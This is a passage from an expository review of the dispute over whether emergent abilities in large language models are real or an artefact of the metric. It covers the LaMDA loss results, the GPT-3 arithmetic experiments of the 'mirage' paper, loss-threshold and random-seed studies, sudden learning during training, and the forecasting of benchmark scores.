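Wei and colleagues had made a similar comparison in an appendix to the emergence paper, a year before the mirage paper. They plotted LaMDA's cross-entropy loss beside the usual score on six BIG-Bench tasks where its score jumps with scale. The model writes an answer on three of the tasks and chooses one on the other three. If the loss fell while the score was still at chance, the small models would be improving in a way the score did not measure, whereas a flat loss would mean they were not improving.

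The loss fell on all six tasks. This result supports the central point of the mirage paper, and it came from Wei and colleagues, whose claim that paper later challenged. They concluded that the usual scores can hide improvement in small models, but they still considered the tasks emergent because the loss did not indicate where the scores would begin to rise.

For the multiple-choice tasks, the appendix also supports Du and colleagues' objection. As LaMDA grew, its loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right one. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities, so the averages include fewer very large losses. The probabilities of the right and wrong options diverged only at a larger scale, where the scores also rose. Some of the early fall in loss may therefore have come from models becoming less overconfident before they could distinguish right options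 from wrong ones.

The written-answer tasks pose a different problem for the critics, because the metric cannot be the whole explanation if the loss itself bends. On all three tasks, the loss was already falling before the score jumped, then began to fall faster at the same scale as the jump. Wei and colleagues call this bend an "elbow". It is clearest on a task in which the model converts words from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. In his reply to the critics, Jason Wei describes "a large kink" in the loss on this task that would be hard to predict.

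It is unclear how much the elbow proves. Wei and colleagues identified it by eye, and Google had not trained every LaMDA model on the same amount of text. The emergence paper lists 132 billion training tokens for the 29-billion-parameter model, 292 billion for the next size up and 674 billion for the largest. On a plot against parameters, the extra training could steepen the curve at the sizes where the scores jump. A plot against training FLOPs accounts for the extra training, but each of the two largest models used about five times the compute of the next smaller one, so there are very few points from which to judge the shape of the bend.

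Wei and colleagues also scored three written-answer tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provided for them, including several that give partial credit. The scores jumped under every metric, and at the same threshold, according to Jason Wei. Berti and colleagues cite these results as examples of jumps that remain under a continuous metric.

Partial credit does not make a metric smooth, as Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix. BLEU, one of the partial-credit metrics, compares the runs of one to four words that an answer shares with a reference. It multiplies the results for the four lengths together before taking a root, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word run. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum both fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. If the mirage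 paper's account is right, scores on these metrics should jump too. The appendix does not examine BLEURT, another partial-credit metric, which uses a trained model to rate how similar two texts are.

Both sides can therefore accept the same plots. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the gradual change in probabilities as the development of the ability, and the flat scores as a failure to measure it. Wei and colleagues define the ability as getting the answer right, so a falling loss matters to them only if it reveals when that will happen. Their disagreement about transliteration is more factual, because they differ on whether the model's errors fell smoothly. Token edit distance could help to settle this, but neither paper reports it for LaMDA's transliterations, even though the model's outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues used that metric on arithmetic answers they collected from GPT-3.

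## Querying the public GPT-3 models

GPT-3 was the only model family in the original claim that outsiders could query, so Schaeffer and colleagues collected new outputs from it instead of relying on published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" lists four models as available on 15 March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers, and each prompt included two worked examples. The plots show results at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable token, and at temperature 1, where it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

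The addition task was well chosen. Wei and colleagues list four- and five-digit addition as a separate emergent ability that appears at 175 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion for three-digit addition. In OpenAI's own tests in 2020, the largest model got about a quarter of four-digit sums and 29% of two-digit multiplications right, while no smaller model reached 10% on either.

Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from their formulas. Edit distance should improve smoothly with model size even where exact-match accuracy jumps. A test with more questions should show that small models sometimes get the whole answer right. Each extra digit in the answer should cut exact-match accuracy by a constant factor and add a constant amount to edit distance.

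### The same answers under two metrics

For answers of four or five digits, performance on both tasks jumped when scored by exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same outputs by edit distance, and performance improved gradually from the smallest model to the largest. Both plots used the same models, prompts and answers, so only the metric can explain their different shapes.

Errors were already falling with scale among the three smaller models. If those models had been equally bad at addition, their edit distances would have been about the same, and only the largest model's would have dropped.

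A lower edit distance doesn't necessarily mean better arithmetic, though. The sum of 4,815 and 3,327 is 8,142. A model that forgets to carry a one might write 8,132, which is one edit away, but so is 3,142, which is wrong by 5,000. A small model could lower its average edit distance just by learning to write numbers of the right length or to work out the last digit, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues do not break the errors down by position, so it is hard to know how much of the early improvement was progress in addition.

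Brando Miranda, one of the paper's three authors, defended partial credit in a 2024 interview with the website AIhub. He said that pupils who forget to carry a one still get some marks, and that nobody concludes they can't do maths. Jason Wei holds that only the exact sum matters.

### How many questions it takes to detect a small score

A model can score zero on a test without having a true accuracy of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues call the smallest interval a test can measure its *resolution*, a term they borrow from scientific instruments. For a test of N questions, each marked right or wrong, the resolution is 1/N, so a test of 100 questions has no possible score between 0% and 1%.

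If a model's true accuracy is a, the chance that it gets every question wrong is

(1 − a)^N

With the constants used earlier to illustrate the derivation, a model with 1 billion parameters has a true accuracy of about 0.0067 on five-token answers. One with 350 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-3 model on sale, has about 0.0005.

| True accuracy | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions | On 1,000 questions | On 10,000 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer |
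|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | Practically none | Practically none | 59 |
| 0.0067 | 51% | 0.12% (about once in 830 tests) | Practically none | About 450 |
| 0.0005 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | About 6,000 |

Edit distance requires far fewer questions. A hundred five-digit answers contain 500 digits, so even a short test will reveal whether a model gets a third of the digits right.

Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional questions and found that all four models scored above chance on both tasks, even when scored by exact match. They do not say how many questions they used, so readers cannot work out the margin of error. They could have used many questions at little cost. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page that lists retired models, gives prices of $0.40 per million tokens for the smallest GPT-3 model and $20 for the largest. If a question with its two examples takes about 50 tokens, 10,000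 questions would have cost 20 cents on the smallest model and $10 on the largest.

GPT-3's small models appeared to score zero on arithmetic mainly because a score below 1% is barely visible on an ordinary plot. Low resolution was probably not the reason, since OpenAI's 2020 tests used 2,000 questions per task, enough to detect a true accuracy of 0.15% about 95% of the time.

Scoring above chance is also a low bar. The description of the experiment does not define chance for answers that a model writes itself, and some simple strategies do better than picking digits at random. A program that always answers 1,440 would be right on 16 of the 8,100 possible two-digit multiplication questions, or 0.2%. A tiny but real accuracy contradicts the literal claim that the ability is absent in small models, but it is compatible with the working definition used by Wei and colleagues, which requires only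 that small models score near chance. The steady rise in accuracy that Schaeffer and colleagues report among the small models matters more to the dispute, because someone might have used it to predict the later rise.

### Longer answers

The prediction about length is the strictest of the three, because a model's score on one-digit answers determines what its scores on longer answers should be. If a model gets 80% of one-digit answers right, it should get 0.8^5, or 33%, of five-digit answers right, with an average of one wrong digit per answer. Schaeffer and colleagues report that accuracy fell approximately geometrically with length and edit distance grew approximately linearly. They give no figure for how closely the results fit these patterns.

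It is also unclear what they counted as a short answer. The product of two two-digit numbers has at least three digits, and the sum of two four-digit numbers has at least four, yet the plots include answers of one and two digits. They may have scored only part of each answer or included smaller numbers. If they included smaller numbers, the questions with short answers were easier. Accuracy might then have fallen with length because the problems got harder, even if errors did not compound as the formula assumes.

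The formulas count tokens, but the experiment appears to count digits. GPT-3's tokens often contain two or three digits, so a five-digit answer may be only two tokens long. The model outputs all the digits in a token at once, so there is no reason to expect errors within a token to be independent.

For one-token answers, edit distance is just one minus exact match, since the model either writes the right token or doesn't. Miranda said in the interview that the formula predicts sharp jumps even at this length. If it did, switching to edit distance would not remove them. The case against exact match therefore depends on the longer answers.

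### How much four models can show

The experiment's main strength is that it changed only the metric. It also tested the explanation on a model family central to the original claim, using predictions that could have failed. Miranda says the team plotted the formula first and then checked whether real models could reproduce the plot. He also says they worked iteratively, considering several hypotheses and pursuing some of them. This is an ordinary way to do research, but it is weaker than publishing the predictions before collecting the data.

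Four models are too few to establish that the improvement was smooth. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so an abrupt fall in edit distance at 20 billion parameters could have produced the same four points. Schaeffer and colleagues judged the shape of the curves by eye and say the results "qualitatively" match their model. Results from two arithmetic tasks are also weak evidence about the many emergent tasks that involve word meanings or social reasoning.

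They could probably have tested the derivation's assumption that the loss on sums falls smoothly with model size. OpenAI's GPT-3 API gave outsiders enough information about token probabilities to calculate a loss. EleutherAI had used the API to measure how well the same four models predict the last word of a passage. EleutherAI's results, converted to loss, are 2.30, 1.72, 1.39 and 1.09, from smallest model to largest. Similar figures for the correct digits of a sum would have been direct evidence about whether the models' arithmetic improved gradually, but the mirage paper has none.

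The models' history is uncertain too. After EleutherAI estimated the API models' sizes, OpenAI published an index for researchers. A user quotes it in *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI matched the three larger models to research models with 175 billion, 6.7 billion and 1 billion parameters, but described these only as the "most proximate" matches. It omitted the smallest model.

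Schaeffer and colleagues call the family "InstructGPT/GPT-3", which covers two sets of models. The original GPT-3 models only continue text, while OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models further to follow instructions. OpenAI lists one InstructGPT model at each of the three smaller sizes and three versions of the largest. The mirage paper gives the sizes of the models it used but not their names. If the largest received different extra training from the others, some of its advantage might have come from that training. This would affect conclusions about scale but not the comparison between metrics, because both metrics scored the same answers.

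### What remains after the models' withdrawal

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiment. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability*, on 6 July 2023, that it would retire its older text-completion models in six months. It wanted to make better use of its computing capacity and concentrate on its newer chat service, which by then handled 97% of the GPT usage on its API. OpenAI shut down all the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on 4 January 2024, less than ten months after Schaeffer and colleagues recorded which ones were available. Microsoft's cloud customers who had set up the models before the announcement could use them until 5 July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*.

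The replacements could not substitute for the originals. OpenAI planned to redirect requests for the two smaller GPT-3 models to a new model, babbage-002, and requests for the two larger ones to davinci-002. A researcher who reran an old script with the original model names would have received answers from two models while apparently testing four. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, that model's knowledge extends to September 2021, more than a year after the GPT-3 paper came out, so its training data must have been different. OpenAI scheduled both replacements for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and by November its list of upcoming retirements no longer included them.

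With the answers Schaeffer and colleagues collected in 2023, other researchers could calculate margins of error, count mistakes by position and try further metrics. But neither the paper's description of the experiment nor Schaeffer's web page for it links to the outputs or the code, even though the paper warns that withholding models and their outputs can hamper scientific progress. Readers can still check the derivation, take approximate values from the published plots and generate similar sums, but they can't get new answers from the same models.

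*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for scientific purposes, with some notable exceptions. The GPT-3 experiment supports this concern, since its data came from models whose sizes were partly guesswork and which later became unavailable. But Schaeffer and colleagues had little choice, because they were testing a claim about closed models. Results from an open family could not have shown whether the metric caused GPT-3's jump in arithmetic performance.

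## Jumps in models that outsiders trained themselves

Researchers who train their own models do not depend on a developer's API. They keep every output, and they can choose closely spaced sizes or repeat the same training run hundreds of times. But most of them can afford only models far smaller than GPT-3. They can use these small models to test general claims about metrics and jumps, but not to find out what happened inside GPT-3 or PaLM. Such tests have confirmed that a metric alone can make smooth progress look like a jump, and have also found jumps that remain under a continuous metric.

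### Making jumps in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reported jumps in image models, so for the mirage paper they set out to create some. They trained families of small networks and chose metrics that would make jumps appear.

One family consisted of autoencoders, which squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it. Schaeffer and colleagues trained them on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs, and varied the width of the narrow layer. The average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a cutoff c:

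reconstruction score = (test images with squared error below c) / (all test images)

With the cutoff c at 0.003 or 0.004, the score stayed near zero for the smaller networks and then rose steeply. Only particular cutoffs produce this jump, because a very lenient one would pass almost every image from the start and a very strict one would pass none. The score jumps when many images cross the cutoff at about the same network size, which is also necessary for a jump in a multiple-choice score.

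The other two families classified images. Small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, labelled handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. LeNet, an early image-recognition network, labelled handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. When each image counted separately, accuracy rose with network size without a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues then gave a point only if the network labelled every image in a set correctly. This made the curves steep for sets of three Omniglot characters and for sets of six, eight or ten MNIST digits (although the paper's text describes MNIST sets of one to five).

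The MNIST result follows from arithmetic and could have been found without training a network. If four networks of increasing size label 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% of digits correctly, they get ten in a row right 0.1%, 11%, 60% and 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which is sound here because LeNet classifies each digit separately, but not for a language model's tokens.

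Like the derivation, these experiments prove only that a metric can produce a jump. A sudden change in the language models could produce the same curves. Schaeffer and colleagues put each curve beside a published one, such as GPT-3's on MMLU, and describe the match as qualitative. A qualitative match is weak evidence of a shared cause, because many processes produce a curve that is flat and then steep.

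A threshold on each question is not enough to make the average score jump. Ordinary image-classification accuracy is a threshold metric like multiple choice grade, since only the network's top label counts. Yet on MNIST it rose without a jump, in what Schaeffer and colleagues call a "predictable, commonplace" way.

### A threshold in the loss

A jump is evidence against the mirage explanation only if it remains under a metric that can show gradual progress. Du and colleagues looked for such jumps in language models they had trained. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text, rather than model size, which is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. For example, they note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although Meta used less compute to train it.

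Du and colleagues trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the two smaller ones on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model, known as a checkpoint, and tested it. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had nearly the same architecture and learned from the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese.

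Few outsiders could have trained these models. Two of the four authors worked at Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, as well as at Tsinghua University. Training the largest model took 20 days on 2,048 A100 chips. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it used about 4.8×10^23 FLOPs, more than GPT-3 did. The study is therefore the only one in this section that reaches the scale of the disputed jumps.

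Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained under both. The probability of the correct option is the more convincing metric. Each of the four options is correct equally often on these exams, so a model that ignores the question gives the correct option an average probability of exactly 0.25, however confident it is. The Brier score also improves when a model merely becomes less confident, a weakness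 that Du and colleagues point to in the LaMDA rescoring. In their own models it improved before the threshold but got no better than 0.75, which is what the squared errors on the four options add up to when a model gives each option equal probability.

This is a counterexample to the idea that a continuous metric will always reveal early progress. Very small gains could still have escaped notice, because the accuracy of random guessing on the test's 14,042 MMLU questions varies by about 0.4 percentage points by chance, and the paper shows the flat stretch only in a plot.

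The evidence from the math problems is weaker, because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match. All the evidence for the threshold on these four tests also comes from three training runs, because the 28 other models stayed near chance. Du and colleagues could not confirm the threshold on the open models then available, because the largest Pythia model did no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints. They did find similar turning points in their own models on three BIG-Bench tasks from the emergence paper.

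They propose a new definition on this basis. An ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With performance scaled so that guessing counts as zero, they write

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. To connect this to size, they use a scaling law for models trained on a fixed number of tokens:

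L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss drops below η once N exceeds

N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose N₀ is 500 million, α is 0.25, L∞ is 1.7 and η is 2.2. The ability then appears at 8 billion parameters. If training on more text lowers L∞ to 1.6, the ability appears at 3.9 billion. A threshold in loss therefore implies a threshold in size, but that size depends on the training data.

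Performance also changes less abruptly at the threshold than the word *jump* suggests. In the same example, going from 8 to 64 billion parameters lowers the loss only from 2.2 to 2.0, and Du and colleagues say that performance climbs gradually as the loss falls below 2.2. Their curves bend upward at the threshold, much like the "elbow" that Wei and colleagues had seen in LaMDA's loss. Such a bend supports the claim that smaller models' scores don't predict the improvement, but not the claim that an ability appears almost at once.

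### Two clusters of outcomes

Developers usually train one model of each size, so their plots can't show whether a second training run would have turned out the same way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues at Harvard tested this by training hundreds of small transformers at each of several sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their seed, a number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the order in which it sees its training examples.

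One task was adding long numbers. The models trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones, with 200 seeds at each size. The models wrote the digits in reverse order and were given hints about each digit's position to make the task feasible. The other task was counting from one number to another. The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds at each size.

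At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer problems and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Suppose, for illustration, that every successful run scores 90% and every failed run 5%.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
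| Second | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Third | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| Fourth | 55% | 52% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises steadily. The most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the third and fourth sizes, although the share of successes rises by only ten percentage points there. A developer who trains each size once gets one random score from each row. About 46% of plots of those scores would have a single clean jump, which could come at any of the four steps, and about half would drop back at least once after a success.

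Zhao and colleagues found similar variety in their real models. With one seed, performance jumped at a certain model size, and with another it rose almost in a straight line. They think the same randomness explains why scores on some BIG-Bench tasks go up and down as models get larger.

Exact match might have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer and averaged it over all answers. The clusters remained. A sceptic could object that this measure is almost as strict as exact match, because one badly predicted digit is enough to give the whole answer a bad score. They chose it for that sensitivity, because errors were rare and an average over every token would have hidden them. The measure is continuous, but it doesn't give partial credit as edit distance does.

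Their experiment on MMLU avoids this problem. They took two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times with different random values to imitate 80 training runs with much less compute. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10% they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. The ordinary loss on MMLU questions also formed clusters at the 10% mixture, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The training loss did not cluster.

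Guessing would earn 25%, so a score near zero means that the model did not produce a valid option at all. The clusters therefore differed mainly in their ability to answer in the required format. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes MMLU's jump with scale to the same cause. If so, the jump is weak evidence of greater knowledge. But Du and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the full explanation, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format.

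The larger Qwen model's runs did not split at the 10% mixture, and all of them scored around 25% or higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, but they trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

In another experiment, on English grammar, larger models had more divided results. Small transformers had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front gets this wrong. Most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

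The results don't fully support either side of the dispute. Scores on a continuous measure formed clusters, which means that some models had the ability and others did not. Smooth improvement in every model would not produce this pattern. But the chance of success changed gradually with size, so the size at which a single series of models jumps depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change with size, when highly successful runs on the addition task first appeared at three layers. They interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only in much larger models, so a developer who trained each size once would probably have overestimated the threshold.

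Nobody has trained a model as large as GPT-3 with hundreds of seeds, and the cost makes it unlikely that an outsider will. We therefore don't know whether GPT-3's arithmetic would have jumped at the same size in a second run. Luck could also partly explain why LaMDA's arithmetic jumped at a larger size than GPT-3's.

### Sudden learning during training

Other researchers have looked for abrupt changes during the training of a single model. Several focus on attention, the mechanism in a transformer that sets how much each earlier token influences a prediction. Attention is sparse when almost all the weight falls on a few tokens.

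In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires sparse attention. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, and the right output depends only on the last one. The network has to learn which vector matters and what to do with it. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the last vector gets only 1/T of the weight and the network learns slowly how to use it. Once it has learned a little, attending more to that vector reduces the error, and the extra attention speeds up the rest of the learning. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

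In a simplified network that Zucchet and colleagues could analyse mathematically, the length of the flat stretch followed

plateau length ≈ constant × T × √d

Doubling the sequence length doubled the wait. In ordinary two-layer transformers, doubling the length multiplied the wait by about 1.7, and doubling d multiplied it by about 2.4. Repeating the relevant vector within the sequence shortened the wait.

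The sharp drop is in the loss itself, so a different metric would not remove it. It is also predictable, because the formula gives its timing. But the exponents changed with the architecture and the training method, so nobody can apply the formula to a large language model. In the monograph, Zhao regards solvable models with known mechanisms as the most useful theory of emergence, and lists proving such exponents for more realistic forms of attention as an open problem.

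Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same process in real language models. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. EleutherAI has published 154 checkpoints for every run, so outsiders can study how each model changed during training without paying to train it themselves.

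In one test, the models read a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the 143,000 steps.

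Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention caused the rise. They took the last checkpoint before it and gave that checkpoint attention patterns from the next one, leaving everything else unchanged. Transplanting the patterns of 16 attention heads, the units that each compute one pattern, recovered most of the gain. They had picked those heads for their effect on the same prompt, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The evidence was clearer in a synthetic puzzle where the correct attention pattern is known. With 512 cells in each state of the puzzle, a network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased its attention toward the relevant cells, it began to learn after about 100 steps.

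The probability of the correct token is a continuous measure, so these results contradict any general claim that jumps vanish under continuous measures. But each curve shows one model's response to one prompt. In an appendix, Baherwani and colleagues report that this probability rises at different points in training for different prompts on the same task. A benchmark score, which averages over many questions, would therefore rise more gradually than any single curve.

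In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a far smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the words it produced during training, including their average length and how many were real words. These measures changed together at an early point in training, when the output turned from fragments into coherent words, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual at that point.

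Hong and Hong consider this a genuine reorganisation because they measured it with continuous statistics rather than a pass mark. But the mirage explanation fits at least part of it. A model that writes letter by letter produces a real word only if all the letters fit together, so counting correct words works much like exact match. If the chance that each letter fits rises from 60% to 90%, the chance of a correct six-letter word rises from 5% to 53%. Schaeffer and colleagues would predict a smooth loss curve with a sudden change in the number of correct words. The experiment also used a single model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

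### The order in which skills appear

The order in which models learn skills might be predictable, even if nobody can predict when a model will learn each one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this on nine open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. One composite task, turning *run* into *RUNNING*, combines changing the verb form with capitalizing the letters. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from its first trillion training tokens and recorded when accuracy first passed a fixed level, such as 80%.

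The models learned the skills in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then logic and basic world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Liu and colleagues say this covers 45 pairs of models, although nine models make only 36 pairs. The agreement did not hold when they counted a skill as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score.

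Composite tasks usually appeared after the simple tasks they contain. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models build skills on top of one another, but exact-match scoring, which they used throughout, would produce much of the same pattern. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes both only 72% of the time. It would pass the 80% mark on both simple tasks and miss it on the composite one, even if all three scores were rising smoothly.

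They also predicted how accuracy on a composite task changed during training, using only the model's internal representations of the tasks and its results on the other tasks. On average, the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This shows that related skills develop together, but it is not a forecast, because the predictions rely on the other tasks' results from the same stage of training.

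Liu and colleagues state that they measured the order in which skills emerge, not how sharply they emerge, so their results don't show whether skills appear suddenly. The study suggests that someone who knows which skills a larger model already has could guess which simple ones it will gain next. It gives less reason to expect this for abilities that matter for safety, because the tasks had to be easy enough for models with 1 billion parameters to eventually solve.

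### From training time to model size

The emergence paper's claim was about models of different sizes, whereas most of these later experiments follow individual models through training. Schaeffer and colleagues draw this distinction in an appendix, where they separate emergent abilities, which are differences between models in a family, from grokking, in which a single model fits its training examples early but handles new ones correctly only after much more training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, calls both kinds of change *phase transitions* without assuming that they are discontinuous. It concludes that scaling laws fitted to small models offer limited insight into larger ones. Experiments on training time alone cannot support that conclusion, because they don't compare models of different sizes.

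The two kinds of change are connected, however. Suppose larger models learn a skill earlier, as Baherwani and colleagues found. A model with 25 million parameters might need 200,000 steps, one with 100 million might need 100,000, and one with 400 million might need 50,000. If a developer trains all three for 143,000 steps, only the two larger ones learn the skill, and a plot of the finished models shows a jump between 25 and 100 million parameters. If the developer trains them for 250,000 steps, all three learn it and the plot shows no jump.

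Sudden learning during training can therefore produce a real jump in ability between model sizes, which would remain under any metric. But the size at which the jump appears depends on how long the developer trains the models, just as Du and colleagues' threshold depends on the amount of data. A small model that lacks an ability may only need more training. The timing of the sudden learning also varies randomly, so one model may learn an ability before training ends while another of the same size does not.

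Applying any of this to much larger models requires further assumptions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied what researchers can learn from models with 4 to 268 million parameters. They accept that models with equal loss have similar abilities, but only if the training data stays the same. Du and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. A loss of 2.2 in their models does not correspond to a loss of 2.2 in GPT-3, which learned from different text. Lourie and colleagues also cite Du's and Zhao's teams for the view that better metrics make scaling more regular, but not fully regular.

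Another difficulty is that, in their own experiments, small models were much more sensitive than large ones to training settings such as the learning rate. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The usual power law for loss was not visible with only 4 or 16 settings tried at each size, but it became accurate with 256. If a developer tries the same small number of settings at every size, the small models are likely to fall further short of their best performance than the large ones, and some of the apparent gain from size would then come from better settings. Lourie and colleagues did not test whether this contributed to any published jump.

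Careful tuning did not make long-range predictions reliable either. Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law separately to several samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near those sizes but diverged far beyond them. These curves predicted loss, the most regular quantity in this dispute, and scores on individual tasks are harder to extrapolate.

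## Whether a smooth metric can predict the jump

In May 2023 Jason Wei replied to the mirage paper and similar criticisms in a blog post. He accepted that some jumps become smooth curves under a softer metric, but argued that for many tasks only the exact answer matters. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei saw little use in giving partial credit for 37, even if it is closer than −2.591.

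He allowed that it would be "very significant" if researchers could use a smooth substitute to forecast the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. His own team had not been able to tell from the early fall in LaMDA's loss when the model's scores would rise. He described a test in which researchers would forecast a large model's loss from small models, then convert that loss into an exact-match score.

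The mirage paper plotted its curves using models that had already been trained. It could therefore test whether a smooth curve underlies the jump, but not whether anyone could have used that curve to predict the jump before the large model existed.

If the mirage paper's formula were exactly right, forecasting would be easy. Taking the logarithm of its exact-match formula gives

−log(exact match) = L × (N/c)^α

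so every tenfold increase in parameters divides the left-hand side by the same factor. In the worked example from the derivation, the left-hand side is 12.6 for the model with 10^8 parameters and 5.0 for the one with 10^9, a ratio of 2.5. Dividing by 2.5 twice more gives 2.0 and 0.8, which correspond to scores of 14% and 45% for the two larger models. A tester could therefore predict the jump from two models that both seem to score zero. But the tester would have to measure a success rate of about four in a million, and the ratio would have to stay constant. Most later attempts ran into at least one of these difficulties.

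### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had come out two months before Wei's post, and it contained a forecast of this kind. The test was HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write Python functions. OpenAI measured the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that work, on smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted

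−average log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. This is the mirage paper's formula with compute in place of parameters. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one plotted. OpenAI reports that predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one, but it gives no error figures. The average log pass rate also differs from the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is about 46%, but averaging the logs and converting back gives about 9.5%.

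This is good evidence that an exact score can be predictable across a thousandfold range of compute, but weak evidence about abilities that small models lack. OpenAI could not estimate very low pass rates, so it restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The 15 problems it left out were the ones most likely to show a jump. OpenAI also said that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which scores fall with scale before they rise. Outsiders cannot repeat the forecast because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

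### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues attempted an open version in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). Their method, PassUntil, asks a model the same question until it has answered correctly once or twice, or has made about 100,000 tries. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tries. A model that first succeeds on its 50,000th try scores 0.00002, where an ordinary test would show zero.

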